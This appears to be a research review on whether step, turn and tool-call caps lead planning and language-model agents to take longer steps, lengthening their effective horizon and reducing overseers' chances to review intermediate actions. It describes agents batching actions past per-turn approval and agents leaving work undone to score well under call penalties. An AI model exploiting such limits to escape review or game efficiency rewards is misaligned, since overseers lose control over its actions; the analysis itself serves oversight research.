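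If b is 1, halving the cap doubles the length of each step and leaves the reach unchanged, as in the corridor when disturbances are rare. If b is 0, steps stay the same length and halving the cap halves the reach. If b is 0.5, halving the cap reduces the reach by about 29 percent, which is less than the cap's designers might expect.

The researchers could test whether compounding prediction errors explain the longer jumps by repeating the experiment with the real simulator in place of the learned model, counting each simulated jump as one step. If tighter caps still produced longer jumps, prediction errors could not be the reason. If the jumps were short at every cap, prediction errors had probably caused the longer jumps in the original experiment.

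The agents should also train with and without a leaf value. With an accurate leaf value, the cap should have little effect on step length. If jumps still got longer as the cap tightened, there would have to be some other cause. Varying the leaf value's accuracy would show how good it has to be before the incentive to take longer jumps disappears.

A tight cap also reduces computation, because each plan needs fewer predictions. In some runs, the researchers should therefore let agents with tight caps compare more plans, so that every agent makes the same total number of predictions. For example, an agent with a cap of four could compare four times as many plans as one with a cap of sixteen.

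Finally, the researchers would need to test agents with fixed step lengths to find out which length works best under each cap. Suppose the learning agents kept their steps short. If the fixed-length agents also did best with short steps, the cap would have worked as intended. If they did better with long steps, the cap would have worked only because training failed to find them, and agents trained with a better method might get around it.

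## What keeps learned steps from growing?

An agent that takes long steps reacts less often and has to predict further ahead. If these drawbacks are large enough, training under a cap will leave the steps short. The cap may also create little pressure to take longer steps, because the agent can judge distant outcomes in another way or gains nothing from considering them.

### Carrying on without looking

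*Discovering Temporal Structure* names commitment as a possible drawback of following each option until it ends. The agent can't switch to another option midway, even if it enters a state where the current one has become a bad choice. The option's policy can still adjust its actions to each new state. Commitment is stricter when an agent carries out a list of actions without observing the new states, as the model in *PACE* does.

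One failure from that work shows the risk of committing to several moves at once. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. An agent that always made four moves at a time pushed one box too far and wedged it in a corner. This made the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent wasted its five remaining decisions on it.

In a text-based science task, an agent that always took eight actions at a time had to find out whether an apricot conducts electricity. In one batch, it tried to wire the apricot into a circuit, looked at the light bulb, and put the apricot in the box for conductors. All five wiring attempts failed, but the agent had already chosen its answer. The episode ended in failure after three of the eighteen allowed decisions.

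The model often chose long steps in Sokoban, even though we might expect such failures to keep a trained agent's steps short, especially in that game. When it could choose its own step length, it picked the longest option, eight moves, in 62.1 percent of its Sokoban decisions, compared with only 10.9 percent in a sliding-tile puzzle, where the player can undo every move.

The limit on decisions probably explains this. The model could make at most six decisions per puzzle in Sokoban and fifteen in the sliding puzzle. Six decisions of four moves each allow only 24 moves, and the trained model used about 30 per episode in Sokoban. The games also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the risk of irreversible mistakes did not keep steps short under Sokoban's tight limit.

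On household tasks in simulated rooms, the model chose eight actions at a time in 69.0 percent of its decisions when the room layouts were new, compared with 30.2 percent when it had seen the layouts in training, so unfamiliar surroundings did not lead it to take shorter steps.

An agent that can vary its step length may also avoid much of the disadvantage of committing to long steps. On the science tasks of medium length, the model chose eight actions in most of its decisions, but its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than when it had to take eight every time. A few well-timed short steps may explain the difference, although the results don't show which choices helped. In both puzzles, the model took longer steps close to the solution and shorter ones further away.

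### Errors that grow along an option

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) treats commitment mathematically. It defines a commitment loss, which captures the trade-off between paying for each decision and relying on an imperfect model for the length of an option. The paper considers two sources of error:

- The agent has learned its model from a limited amount of data, so its predictions contain statistical errors that interact with the length of the option.
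- Something outside the agent's control affects the results, and the agent observes it only when one option ends and the next begins. In between, it changes unseen, and the plan no longer fits the situation.

For both cases, the paper solves for the best termination behaviour, given the deliberation cost and the size of the error.

A much simpler calculation (not the paper's own) shows how such a trade-off can work. Suppose an option stops with probability β at each tick, and each new choice costs η. Suppose also that the agent loses a little reward at every tick because of errors, and that this loss grows by e with each tick since its last choice. On average, the agent made its last choice (1 − β)/β ticks ago, so its average cost per tick is

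$$\eta\beta + e\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad \beta = \sqrt{e/\eta}.$$

With η = 0.02 and e = 0.0002, the best β is 0.1, so options last ten ticks on average. The best average length doubles to twenty ticks if the penalty for each decision, η, is four times as large, and halves to five if the rate at which errors grow, e, is four times as large. If e is as large as η, the agent does best to choose again at every tick.

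More data affects the two sources of error differently. Statistical errors often shrink with the square root of the amount of data. If e shrank at that rate, a hundred times as much data would cut it to a tenth, and the best options would be about three times as long.

More data helps less when the agent can't see what is changing. For example, a delivery robot might check the traffic only when it chooses its next street. It can learn from past data how often vans block the road, but it has to look to find out whether a van has just blocked this one.

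An agent that replans at every tick, as Farebrother and colleagues' agents did, observes its current state each time, however long the steps it imagines. In the corridor with two rewards, an agent could imagine four steps of six cells each, move one cell, and plan again. It would then correct every disturbance and be certain to collect the larger reward.

This works only if the agent's model includes those corrections. A model in which the agent always finishes its jumps would undervalue the larger reward when disturbances are common, and the agent would take the smaller one. Assuming commitment can therefore discourage long imagined steps even when the agent is free to change course, but only because the model underestimates what the agent can do.

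### When longer options make agents worse

Designers have to tune a fixed deliberation cost to each task, so researchers have tried two ways of adjusting the cost automatically. The results show that an agent's options can be too long.

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (2025), made the cost depend on how long the agent has stayed with an option:

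$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

Here n is a count that starts at zero when the agent switches to a different option and rises as it keeps the same one. The cost is therefore 1 just after a switch, then a half, then a third. (In the published pseudocode, the count changes only when an option ends, not at every tick.)

The researchers compared this method with option-critic without a cost, using ten training runs for each task. The method's average rewards were 15 to 26 percent higher on three tasks and 89 percent higher on a simulated four-legged robot. They did not report a comparison with a fixed cost on these tasks. They also warned that the agent could depend too much on a single option.

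Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, based the cost on what the agent would give up by switching. If Q(s, o) is the value of staying with option o in state s, the target for the cost is

$$C(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o'\neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}.$$

If the current option has a value of 5.00 and the best alternative 4.80, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.20 for ending the current option. If the alternative rises to 5.10, the penalty drops to zero. The agent has to learn this penalty through a separate objective, because if it adjusted the penalty to increase its reward after penalties, it would learn to set the penalty to zero.

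This method also removes the obstacle to longer options that Liu and Jing identified. It gives the best option a positive margin over the others, so training makes that option less likely to stop.

Ammoura and colleagues compared the methods in a grid of four rooms, with ten training runs for each. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode. The table shows averages, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

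| Cost of ending an option | Average option length (ticks) | Steps to the goal | Option endings per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 ± 0.06 | 26.56 ± 9.06 | 17.11 ± 7.31 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 1.73 ± 0.18 | 32.99 ± 20.55 | 18.45 ± 13.26 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 2.33 ± 0.50 | 30.23 ± 8.55 | 11.47 ± 3.57 |
| Depends on duration | 27.28 ± 16.65 | 68.67 ± 36.03 | 1.55 ± 0.58 |
| Depends on value gap | 2.99 ± 1.45 | 19.11 ± 4.89 | 6.72 ± 1.76 |

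The agents with the longest options took more than three times as many steps as those with the value-gap cost, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The fixed-cost agents also took more steps than those with no cost, but their results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

The duration-dependent cost probably produced such long options because it starts so high. Just after a switch, the cost of ending an option is 1, which equals the entire reward for reaching the goal in this task. When the count reaches nine, the cost is still 0.1, ten times the larger of the two fixed costs.

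A single option can contain the whole solution to a task, so long options do not have to make an agent slow. The options in this experiment may not have been good enough to solve the task alone. In Liu and Jing's experiments, several options helped because they made up for each other's mistakes, and an agent that keeps one option for 27 ticks gets little of this help.

Ammoura and colleagues also tested how quickly agents adapt, using a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. They moved the goal after 250 training episodes. The table again shows averages over ten runs, with standard deviations. All these agents used the same discount factor.

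| | Fixed cost | Depends on duration | Depends on value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the goal moved | 92.6 ± 10.2% | 95.3 ± 3.6% | 99.2 ± 0.4% |
| Success in the first 10 episodes afterwards | 18.0 ± 38.2% | 15.0 ± 26.8% | 52.0 ± 27.4% |
| Success in all 250 episodes afterwards | 87.8 ± 6.3% | 89.3 ± 11.0% | 96.8 ± 3.7% |
| Steps per episode afterwards | 1,501 ± 681 | 1,403 ± 1,070 | 561 ± 352 |

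The averages for the first ten episodes hide large differences between runs. With a fixed cost, the average was 18.0 percent and the standard deviation was 38.2. This is possible only if eight of the ten runs failed every time, one succeeded in eight episodes, and one succeeded in all ten. The value-gap agents probably adapted faster, but ten runs give only a rough idea of how much faster.

They were also doing better before the goal moved, which may explain part of their lead afterwards. Ammoura and colleagues did not report how long the options were in this game, so we can't tell from the results whether the other agents adapted slowly because their options were too long.

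None of these agents planned, so longer options did not help them look further ahead. If an agent's planning steps were capped, the drawbacks of long options would discourage it from making them too long, but longer options might still be worth having, as six-cell steps were in the corridor.

### Leaf values as a substitute for depth

An agent with accurate leaf values doesn't need long steps. Suppose the agent in the corridor can imagine only one step of one cell and is standing next to the smaller reward. It compares that reward, worth 1, with the leaf value of walking past it. Walking past is really worth 10, because the agent decides again at every cell and can correct every disturbance. The agent chooses correctly as long as its estimate is above 1, so even a very inaccurate leaf value would remove the advantage of longer steps.

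Real choices are often closer than this, and then accuracy matters more. If leaf values are wrong by at most ε, and a plan reaches d ticks ahead, these errors can change the estimated value of the plan by at most

$$\gamma^{d}\,\varepsilon.$$

If leaf values can be wrong by ε, discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the possible error they add to a plan's value to 0.96ε for a plan that reaches 4 ticks and 0.79ε for one that reaches 24. When ε is 5, the longer plan's possible error is almost 0.9 smaller. When ε is only 0.1, the difference is less than 0.02, and a slightly worse prediction over the longer distance would cancel the benefit.

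Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, ran an experiment quite close to a step cap with leaf values. They used MuZero, the system that Huang and colleagues later extended with options. They limited each imagined course of action to one, two, three or five steps, or set no limit, while keeping the number of simulations the same. When a course of action reached the limit, the search used the learned value of its last state. After training, they turned the search off and tested what the agents had learned.

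The limit made little difference on most of the eight tasks. Two imagined steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and on a small Go board, although deeper search helped in both. Deeper search also helped in the Atari game Ms. Pacman and in a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, but it made the results worse in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

Every imagined step in this experiment covered one action, so the agents could not respond to the limit by taking longer steps. The results suggest that longer steps would have helped little on most of these tasks. But leaf values may not entirely remove the advantage of longer steps. OptionZero scored higher than MuZero on Atari games, even though both use leaf values.

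Better predictions also added little once the agents had finished training. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Even with many more simulations, the typical score rose by only about 2 percentage points. With the learned model, raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the typical score by nearly 5 points, possibly because prediction errors built up.

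Learned values can be inaccurate, though. Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a planner that tries every action in turn, instead of favouring the actions the agent would normally take. In Sokoban, five simulations with this planner amount to looking one step ahead with each of the five actions and choosing the one with the highest value. The agents did far worse this way than without any planning, although five simulations would have been enough to play optimally if the leaf values had been perfect.

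The values of actions the agents rarely took during training were badly wrong, and the planner often chose an action because of such an error. This also happened when the planner used the real simulator, so prediction errors were not the cause. A planner that relies on leaf values may therefore work well in familiar situations but badly when it considers something unusual.

Unfamiliar surroundings cause a similar problem. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning with the real simulator helped most when the agents had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below what agents could achieve by training directly on the new mazes. So an agent with good leaf values for its usual work might have some reason to take longer steps on a new task.

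Accurate leaf values weaken the pressure for longer steps because the agent already takes the distant future into account, but this is a drawback for a designer who wants a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent in the corridor shows its overseers a plan one cell long. They would see it walk past the smaller reward, and the leaf value, a single number, would be the only sign that it was heading for something twenty cells away.

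### When a shorter horizon works better

In some tasks, an agent does better when it gives less weight to distant rewards, even if its designers care about those rewards. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies when this happens. The paper uses "short planning horizon" to mean a low discount factor, not a small number of imagined steps. Its results are therefore about the objective horizon, but they also bear on whether an agent with a cap on planning steps benefits from looking further ahead.

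The loss from planning with a low discount factor, which shortens the planning horizon, has two parts: bias, which comes from giving too little weight to later rewards, and variance, which comes from errors in the agent's model. A longer horizon reduces the bias but can make the agent more sensitive to those errors. When data is scarce, a shorter horizon may therefore lead to a smaller total loss.

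The bias depends on how much the agent's choices matter. For any finite task, there is a discount factor, written here as γ_B, above which the best policy no longer changes. If the agent uses a lower discount factor γ, the bias is at most

$$\frac{\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,D\,(\gamma_B-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_B)\big(1-\gamma_B(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2})\big)}.$$

D is the largest difference in value between any two states. δ measures how much the effects of the agents' actions differ in states where the short-sighted and far-sighted agents choose different actions. It ranges from 0, when both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, to 2, when they lead to entirely different states.

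With γ_B = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the bias could be as large as D if δ is 2, but it is at most about 0.17D if δ is 0.02. An agent loses little by being short-sighted if its choices barely affect what happens next, and it can safely consider only the next reward if they have no effect at all.

An agent that can't see the whole situation also has less control over what happens next. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states each, then made groups of states look identical to the agent. γ_B tended to be lower when the agent could tell fewer states apart. When all ten states looked the same, an agent that considered only the immediate reward did as well as any other.

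A similar effect appeared in a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The experiment used ten agents at each of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and different amounts of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor worked best, but with moderate noise, a lower one could do better. With heavy noise, none of the agents learned the task.

Under conditions like these, a step cap might reduce an agent's performance very little, or even improve it. Premise 3 of the argument, that outcomes beyond the end of a short plan carry reward that counts in training, would still hold. But looking further ahead would not help the agent earn much more of that reward, so training would do little to lengthen its steps.

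### What better models would change

Several of these restraints depend on how well the agent can predict, and designers will keep improving their models. Suppose the agent in the corridor faces no disturbances, but at each cell its prediction may be wrong, which makes the attempt fail. The larger reward, 24 cells away, is worth pursuing if the error rate is below about 9 percent per cell. The rate would have to be below 2.3 percent if the reward were 100 cells away, and below 0.23 percent if it were 1,000 cells away.

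In this example, a model with a tenth of the errors lets the agent usefully look about ten times as far ahead. A cap on the number of steps would not prevent that if each step could get longer. Designers who tested the cap with a poor model could see short steps, conclude that the cap works, and then find that the steps grow with a better model.

Better models do not remove every limit on step length. Unseen changes in the environment still make it risky to act for long without looking, though observing or replanning more often can reduce that risk. Better sensors and a memory of earlier observations can help an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. If distant outcomes depend mostly on chance, or on things the agent can't influence, longer steps are useless even with a good model. Options can also stay short because there are too few of them for the number of tasks, which better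 predictions alone would not change.

Better value estimates reduce the pressure on a capped agent to take longer steps, but they also help it pursue distant rewards with short steps. Short steps alone would therefore not show that an agent was short-sighted. To test for short-sightedness, researchers could offer agents a choice between a small reward nearby and a larger one beyond the end of the plan, first with the leaf value and then without it.

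## Do turn and tool-call limits make language-model agents do more in each turn?

In one training experiment, an agent with a fixed number of steps per task learned to put more actions into each step, which suggests that limits can have this effect. Most other studies limited or penalized tool calls without measuring how much work each call did, so their agents may have done more in each call or may just have stopped making unnecessary ones.

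All of this evidence is indirect, because the limits apply to steps the agent carries out and not to steps it imagines.

### What fits in a turn

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a message that may include tool calls, which are requests to run a command, search the web or click a button. Other software carries out the requests and returns the results, then the model writes its next message. Here, a turn means one pass through this loop, but usage varies. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a turn is one exchange between the user and the agent, which can include several messages and many tool calls.

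A turn has no fixed size. It can hold one command, a batch of calls, or a script that repeats an operation a thousand times.

Suppose a company has changed its support address, and the old one appears in six settings files. An agent that gives one command per turn needs twelve turns to open and edit each file. It could instead write two scripts, one to print every line that contains the old address and one to replace the address in all six files. Under a limit of four turns, the agent could fix all six files with scripts, but only two with single commands.

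Now suppose that an overseer approves each turn before it runs, and that one of the six files is a record nobody should alter. With single commands, she can reject that edit and let the other five go ahead. With scripts, she has the same information, because the first script listed every match, but only one chance to use it. If the replacement contains a mistake, it damages six files before she sees any result. (The scripts do give her less to read, and someone who has to approve twelve nearly identical commands may stop reading them properly.)

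The number of turns is a poor guide to what an agent has done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. The only two that changed anything external were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A ten-turn limit would not have ruled out either action.

### An agent that learned to batch its clicks

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use desktop and web software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agents first learned to imitate 3,578 successful runs by another model, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,900 tasks. A program checked the computer's final state and gave a score from 0 to 1. Each task had a fixed limit on steps.

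Before reinforcement learning, the smaller of the two agents made about one tool call per turn. During training, this rose to between 1.4 and 1.9, although the researchers had not rewarded batching calls. Runs became 33 to 45 percent shorter with no loss of performance.

They attributed the change to the step budget. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i an advantage of

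$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose two of eight attempts finish within the budget and score 1, while the other six run out of steps and score 0. The two that finished have an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the successful attempts saved steps by combining clicks, training makes combined clicks more likely.

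If all eight attempts finish within the step budget and get full marks, they all have an advantage of zero, even if some took half as many turns as others. A budget should therefore encourage batching only on tasks where some attempts run out of steps.

Most of the saving seems to have come from putting more calls in each turn rather than from cutting unnecessary calls. If the agent made the same number of calls as before, making 1.4 calls per turn would shorten its runs by 29 percent, and making 1.9 would shorten them by 47 percent. The reported reductions fall between these figures, so the total number of calls may have changed very little.

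The agent batched predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu, clicking Export and choosing PDF, but not actions whose results it needed to check, such as those that depended on a network response. This resembles the corridor with two rewards, where long steps are better only when disturbances are rare.

An overseer who saw only the agent's screenshots would miss the intermediate states within each batch. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic score can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state, so the score would not help the overseer.

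Both conditions for a limit to lengthen steps hold here. Training could change the number of calls in a turn, and it rewarded the agent for finishing within the budget. But the main text does not compare this budget with a looser one or with none, so it is plausible but not established that the budget lengthened the turns. The way the agent stored its history might also have favoured fewer turns, because placeholders replaced older screenshots and a shorter run could keep more of its history in view.

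### Other reasons to combine steps

Combining steps can make an agent easier to train even when it has plenty of turns. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks that required the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions alone made training unstable. A longer run gives an agent more chances to make mistakes and makes it harder to work out which decisions led to success.

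*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that training became more stable when agents could use larger actions that bundled several steps, or when the goal was divided into subgoals. According to its summary, this improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could also often handle longer ones without more training.

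These results give designers a reason to provide larger actions, but they don't show that a limit leads agents to invent them.

Allowing more actions per turn can also hurt performance. *RAGEN* (2025) describes agents trained on Sokoban with different limits on the number of actions per turn. Agents allowed up to five or six actions did best, and those allowed seven did worse.

Some evidence about reasoning is closer to imagined steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a language model learned to merge several operations into one, which let it solve problems it previously could not solve within a budget. It applied two merged operations correctly to all 42 test circuits, although the variable names were new, and it also used a similar operation that training had never required. The training rewarded only the final answer, so such a reward can be enough to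 teach a model larger reasoning steps. But these steps simplified an expression and did not predict events further in the future, so they are not evidence about how far ahead a model plans.

### Fewer calls or fuller calls?

A price on tool calls gives agents a more direct reason to make fewer of them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More ! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine and to solve mathematics problems by running code. In one version of their method, a correct answer after m tool calls earns

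$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where c is a constant equal to the maximum number of calls. With c = 4, a correct answer is worth 1 without any calls, 0.87 after one call, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four. A wrong answer is worth nothing, however few calls the model made. When the researchers added the score for efficiency to the score for correctness instead of multiplying them, models learned to save calls without getting the answer right.

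The table compares models trained with and without a penalty for tool calls. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are tests of factual knowledge, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test and tool | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without price | Accuracy with price | Calls without price | Calls with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 3 billion | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
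| Natural Questions, search | 7 billion | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| HotpotQA, search | 7 billion | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| AIME 2024, code | 1.5 billion | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2024, code | 7 billion | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Tool calls fell sharply, usually with little loss of accuracy. The penalty on calls may not explain the whole drop on the search tasks, because the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary. But calls also fell on the code tasks, where they left the prompt unchanged.

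The researchers measured "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. For the larger model on Natural Questions, it rose from 0.14 to 0.43. Replacing three vague searches with one detailed search would raise this ratio as much as dropping two unnecessary searches, so the increase doesn't show whether the model did more in each call.

One question that the researchers examined closely shows both ways of reducing searches. The model trained without a penalty for searching made several redundant searches. A model trained with the penalty wrote a more informative query, and another, trained with a different version of the method, answered without searching.

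In the code tasks, a call can contain a whole program, so an agent can fit much more work into each one. The researchers did not report whether programs got longer. However, the larger model averaged 0.7 calls, so it wrote no program in at least a quarter of its attempts. Much of the reduction in calls therefore came from reasoning without the tool.

Other researchers have questioned whether this method's loss of accuracy is small. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports losses for the earlier one that include a drop of 14.2 percent. That comparison allowed only one call per question, so the model could only make the call or skip it, and could not merge several calls into one.

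*ParaAgent* (2026) measures both how many actions an agent packs into each turn and how many it takes in total. Its agent took about two actions per turn, compared with at most 1.1 for the other methods. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, it took 6.6 actions per task, less than a quarter as many as a search-based method with the same underlying model. Packing roughly halved the turns needed for a given number of actions, so taking fewer actions probably reduced the number of turns more. But the agent's designers set out to teach it to batch calls, so its behaviour is not evidence about the effect of limits.

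### Limits that make agents do less

An agent can also save calls by leaving work undone. *ASTRA* (2026) defined precision as the number of sub-tasks an agent solved divided by the number of calls it made. When agents were rewarded for precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, because an agent can stop early without lowering its precision. For example, if a job has five sub-tasks that each take one call, an agent that solves one and stops has a precision of 1, the same as an agent that solves all five.

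Rewarding only the share of sub-tasks solved instead led the agents to make more and more calls until training collapsed. The researchers therefore combined the two measures, so that an agent lost reward for both unnecessary calls and unfinished work.

Tight limits on text can also make an agent do less. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares two versions of an agent for long web searches, with context limits of 128,000 and 64,000 tokens. During training with the smaller limit, many runs were cut off, and then the agent's response length and tool use fell sharply. The 64,000-token version gave a valid answer only 67 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent for the other version. This limit counted tokens rather than turns, so putting the same text into fewer turns would not have saved any tokens.

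The effect of a turn limit also depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compares fixed turn limits during training with an adaptive one. Longer fixed limits raised scores on AppWorld, where tasks can involve several apps, but on BFCL, a test of function calling, they made training unstable and lowered scores. These comparisons don't show whether agents did more in each turn.

### Limits after training

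Developers can also limit turns only after training, when they test or use the agent. For example, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports success rates under different turn limits at evaluation. Such a limit affects which tasks an agent completes, but it can't change what the agent has learned. An agent that knows about the limit may still write a script to save turns if it learned to do so during training.

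A limit on an already trained agent can still affect the next one. If developers keep only the runs that finish within the limit and train a new model to imitate them, the new model will see more examples of batching than if they had kept every run.

Developers can make batching less useful by counting individual tool calls instead of turns. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes excess tool calls and counts three parallel calls as three. For a task that needs four calls, the penalty starts after six. An agent can't avoid this penalty by putting its calls into one turn, but it could still put a loop inside a single call if the tool accepts code.

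A limit on clock time restricts this more, although a fast script can still do a lot in a few seconds. The overseer of the six settings files would do better to limit how many files the agent may change before she checks the result. The agent could then use a script to find the old address, but would still have to stop for her review before it changed all six files.

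## Does a longer step lengthen the horizon that matters for safety?

People who worry about agents with long horizons may mean any of three lengths of time by "horizon", and a longer step does not lengthen all of them.

The horizon that matters for safety could mean any of three things. The first is reach, the distance to the last state of a plan. A planner with a long reach can find schemes whose benefits come late, including some its overseers would never have thought of. The second is the objective horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still count in training. The usual worry about power-seeking is mainly about this horizon, because power tends to bring its benefits later. The third is how long an agent acts without reconsidering. An agent that commits for an hour may carry on with a bad plan after circumstances change, and its overseers get fewer chances to step in.

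The table compares four invented agents. Each has a cap of five imagined steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The discount factor gives an objective horizon of about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, measured in ticks if the discount applies at each tick and in decisions if it applies at each decision.

| Steps | Discount | Reach (ticks) | Objective horizon (ticks) | Time between decisions (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
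| One tick each, new plan every tick | Per tick | 5 | About 100 | 1 |
| Twenty ticks each, new plan every tick | Per tick | 100 | About 100 | 1 |
| Twenty ticks each, carried out in full | Per tick | 100 | About 100 | 20 |
| Twenty ticks each, carried out in full | Per decision | 100 | About 2,000 | 20 |

Longer steps always extend the reach. They lengthen the time between decisions only if the agent carries out each step in full, and they lengthen the objective horizon only if the discount applies per decision.

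The second agent has the same objective as the first but can find better ways to pursue it. That can still matter a great deal. If the first agent has no leaf value, training counts rewards up to about 100 ticks away, while the planner looks only five ticks ahead. Only the cap then keeps the agent from planning for those distant rewards, and longer steps let it plan for them despite the cap.

### Discounting by time or by decision

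With a discount factor of 0.99 per tick, a reward 100 ticks away has a weight of 0.99^100, or 0.37, however long the options last. If the same factor applies per decision instead, the weight depends on how many decisions come before the reward. It is still 0.37 if every option lasts one tick, but 0.90 if options last ten ticks and 0.98 if they last fifty.

If each option lasts d ticks, a discount of γ per decision is equivalent to a discount of γ^(1/d) per tick. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, lengthening options from one tick to ten changes the per-tick discount from 0.99 to about 0.999, so the objective horizon grows from about 100 ticks to about 1,000.

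A designer who wants a short-sighted agent could easily end up with one that looks further ahead than she intended. Suppose she halves the weight of future rewards at every decision, so that a reward five decisions away counts for only 3 percent of its full value. That reward is five ticks away if each decision covers one tick, but 500 ticks away if the agent learns options that last 100 ticks each.

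Discounting per decision also gives an agent a reason to lengthen its options even without a cap. A reward of 10 that is 100 ticks away is worth 3.66 to an agent with one-tick options, 9.04 with ten-tick options and 9.90 with a single option that covers the whole distance. (Penalties create the opposite incentive, because they count for less when more decisions come before them.) Researchers who test whether step caps lengthen options should therefore discount per tick, because otherwise the options might grow under every cap.

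Some language-model agents have no discount of either kind. The desktop agents that learned to batch their clicks received one score for each whole attempt when it ended, so their objective horizon was the whole task, however many clicks they put in a turn. Batching did lengthen the time between looks at the screen.

### Options that stretch the horizon on purpose

In the standard options framework, the discount applies per tick, so an option that lasts 100 ticks multiplies the value of everything after it by γ^100. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) saw this as a defect in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*. They wanted agents to reason over long periods, but high discount factors make learning harder, so practitioners tend to choose fairly low ones.

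They considered an agent that chooses between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. If the rewards are 1 and 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent chooses the larger one only if it is at most 68 ticks further away. On a map big enough to exceed that gap, the agent would choose the smaller reward, even if it had a single option leading straight to each.

Their solution was to use three discount factors. Suppose an option lasts D ticks and ends in state s′. The agent values it as

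$$r_1 + \gamma_r r_2 + \cdots + \gamma_r^{D-1} r_D + \gamma_d\,\gamma_p^{D}\,V(s').$$

The factor γ_r discounts rewards that arrive while the option is running. After the option ends, γ_p discounts later rewards once for every tick the option lasted, and γ_d discounts them once for the decision. The standard framework sets γ_r and γ_p to the same value and γ_d to 1. The researchers proposed making γ_p larger than γ_r, which they called time dilation. If γ_p is 1, the option's length no longer affects the discount on later rewards, and only the number of decisions does.

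Rewards inside an option still lose value at every tick, so the longest options are not always best. Suppose γ_r and γ_d are both 0.99, γ_p is 1, and a reward arrives on the hundredth tick, just as an option ends. The reward's weight is 0.37 if the agent uses a hundred one-tick options, 0.83 if it uses ten options of ten ticks each, and 0.37 again if it uses a single option of 100 ticks.

Time dilation reduces the variance that comes from learning about options from a limited number of samples, but it adds bias. If an option's duration D is sometimes 5 ticks and sometimes 15, the factor γ_p^D ranges from 0.59 to 0.21 when γ_p is 0.9, and from 0.95 to 0.86 when γ_p is 0.99. At γ_p = 1 it doesn't vary at all. Higher discount factors usually make estimates noisier, but here they make them less noisy. This holds best for options that end in states of similar value, such as options that always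 lead to the same doorway. When the end states differ widely in value, heavier discounting may work better.

The bias is the difference between the new values and those the agent would have had with a consistent discount of γ_r per tick. A suitable γ_d can reduce this bias. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the right γ_d removes it entirely, but an agent is unlikely to know that γ_d exactly.

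However, for a designer who chose γ_r to keep the agent short-sighted, this bias includes the extra horizon she wanted to avoid. Removing all of the bias would give the agent exactly the values it had under the original discount and shrink its objective horizon back to its original length.

The researchers tested the idea on small tasks:

- In a grid of four rooms, the options took a random action half the time, so their durations varied a lot. The agent lost less reward through poor estimates as γ_p approached 1, as the theory predicts.
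- In a second grid, the agent chose between rewards of 1 and 2. With the usual discounting, its results got worse as the grid grew. With γ_p at 1 and γ_d below 1, they stayed the same at every size.
- In a chain of states, one direction led to a large reward and the other to a series of smaller rewards with a larger total. When there was no noise and γ_p was higher than γ_r, the agent quickly learned to collect the series, even if γ_r was very low.

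The chain task is the most relevant to safety, because a designer who looked only at γ_r would have expected a short-sighted agent.

The researchers supplied the options in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether agents would lengthen their own. But the researchers suggested that discounting this way might act like a deliberation cost and encourage agents to discover useful options.

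### Can overseers tell how long a step is?

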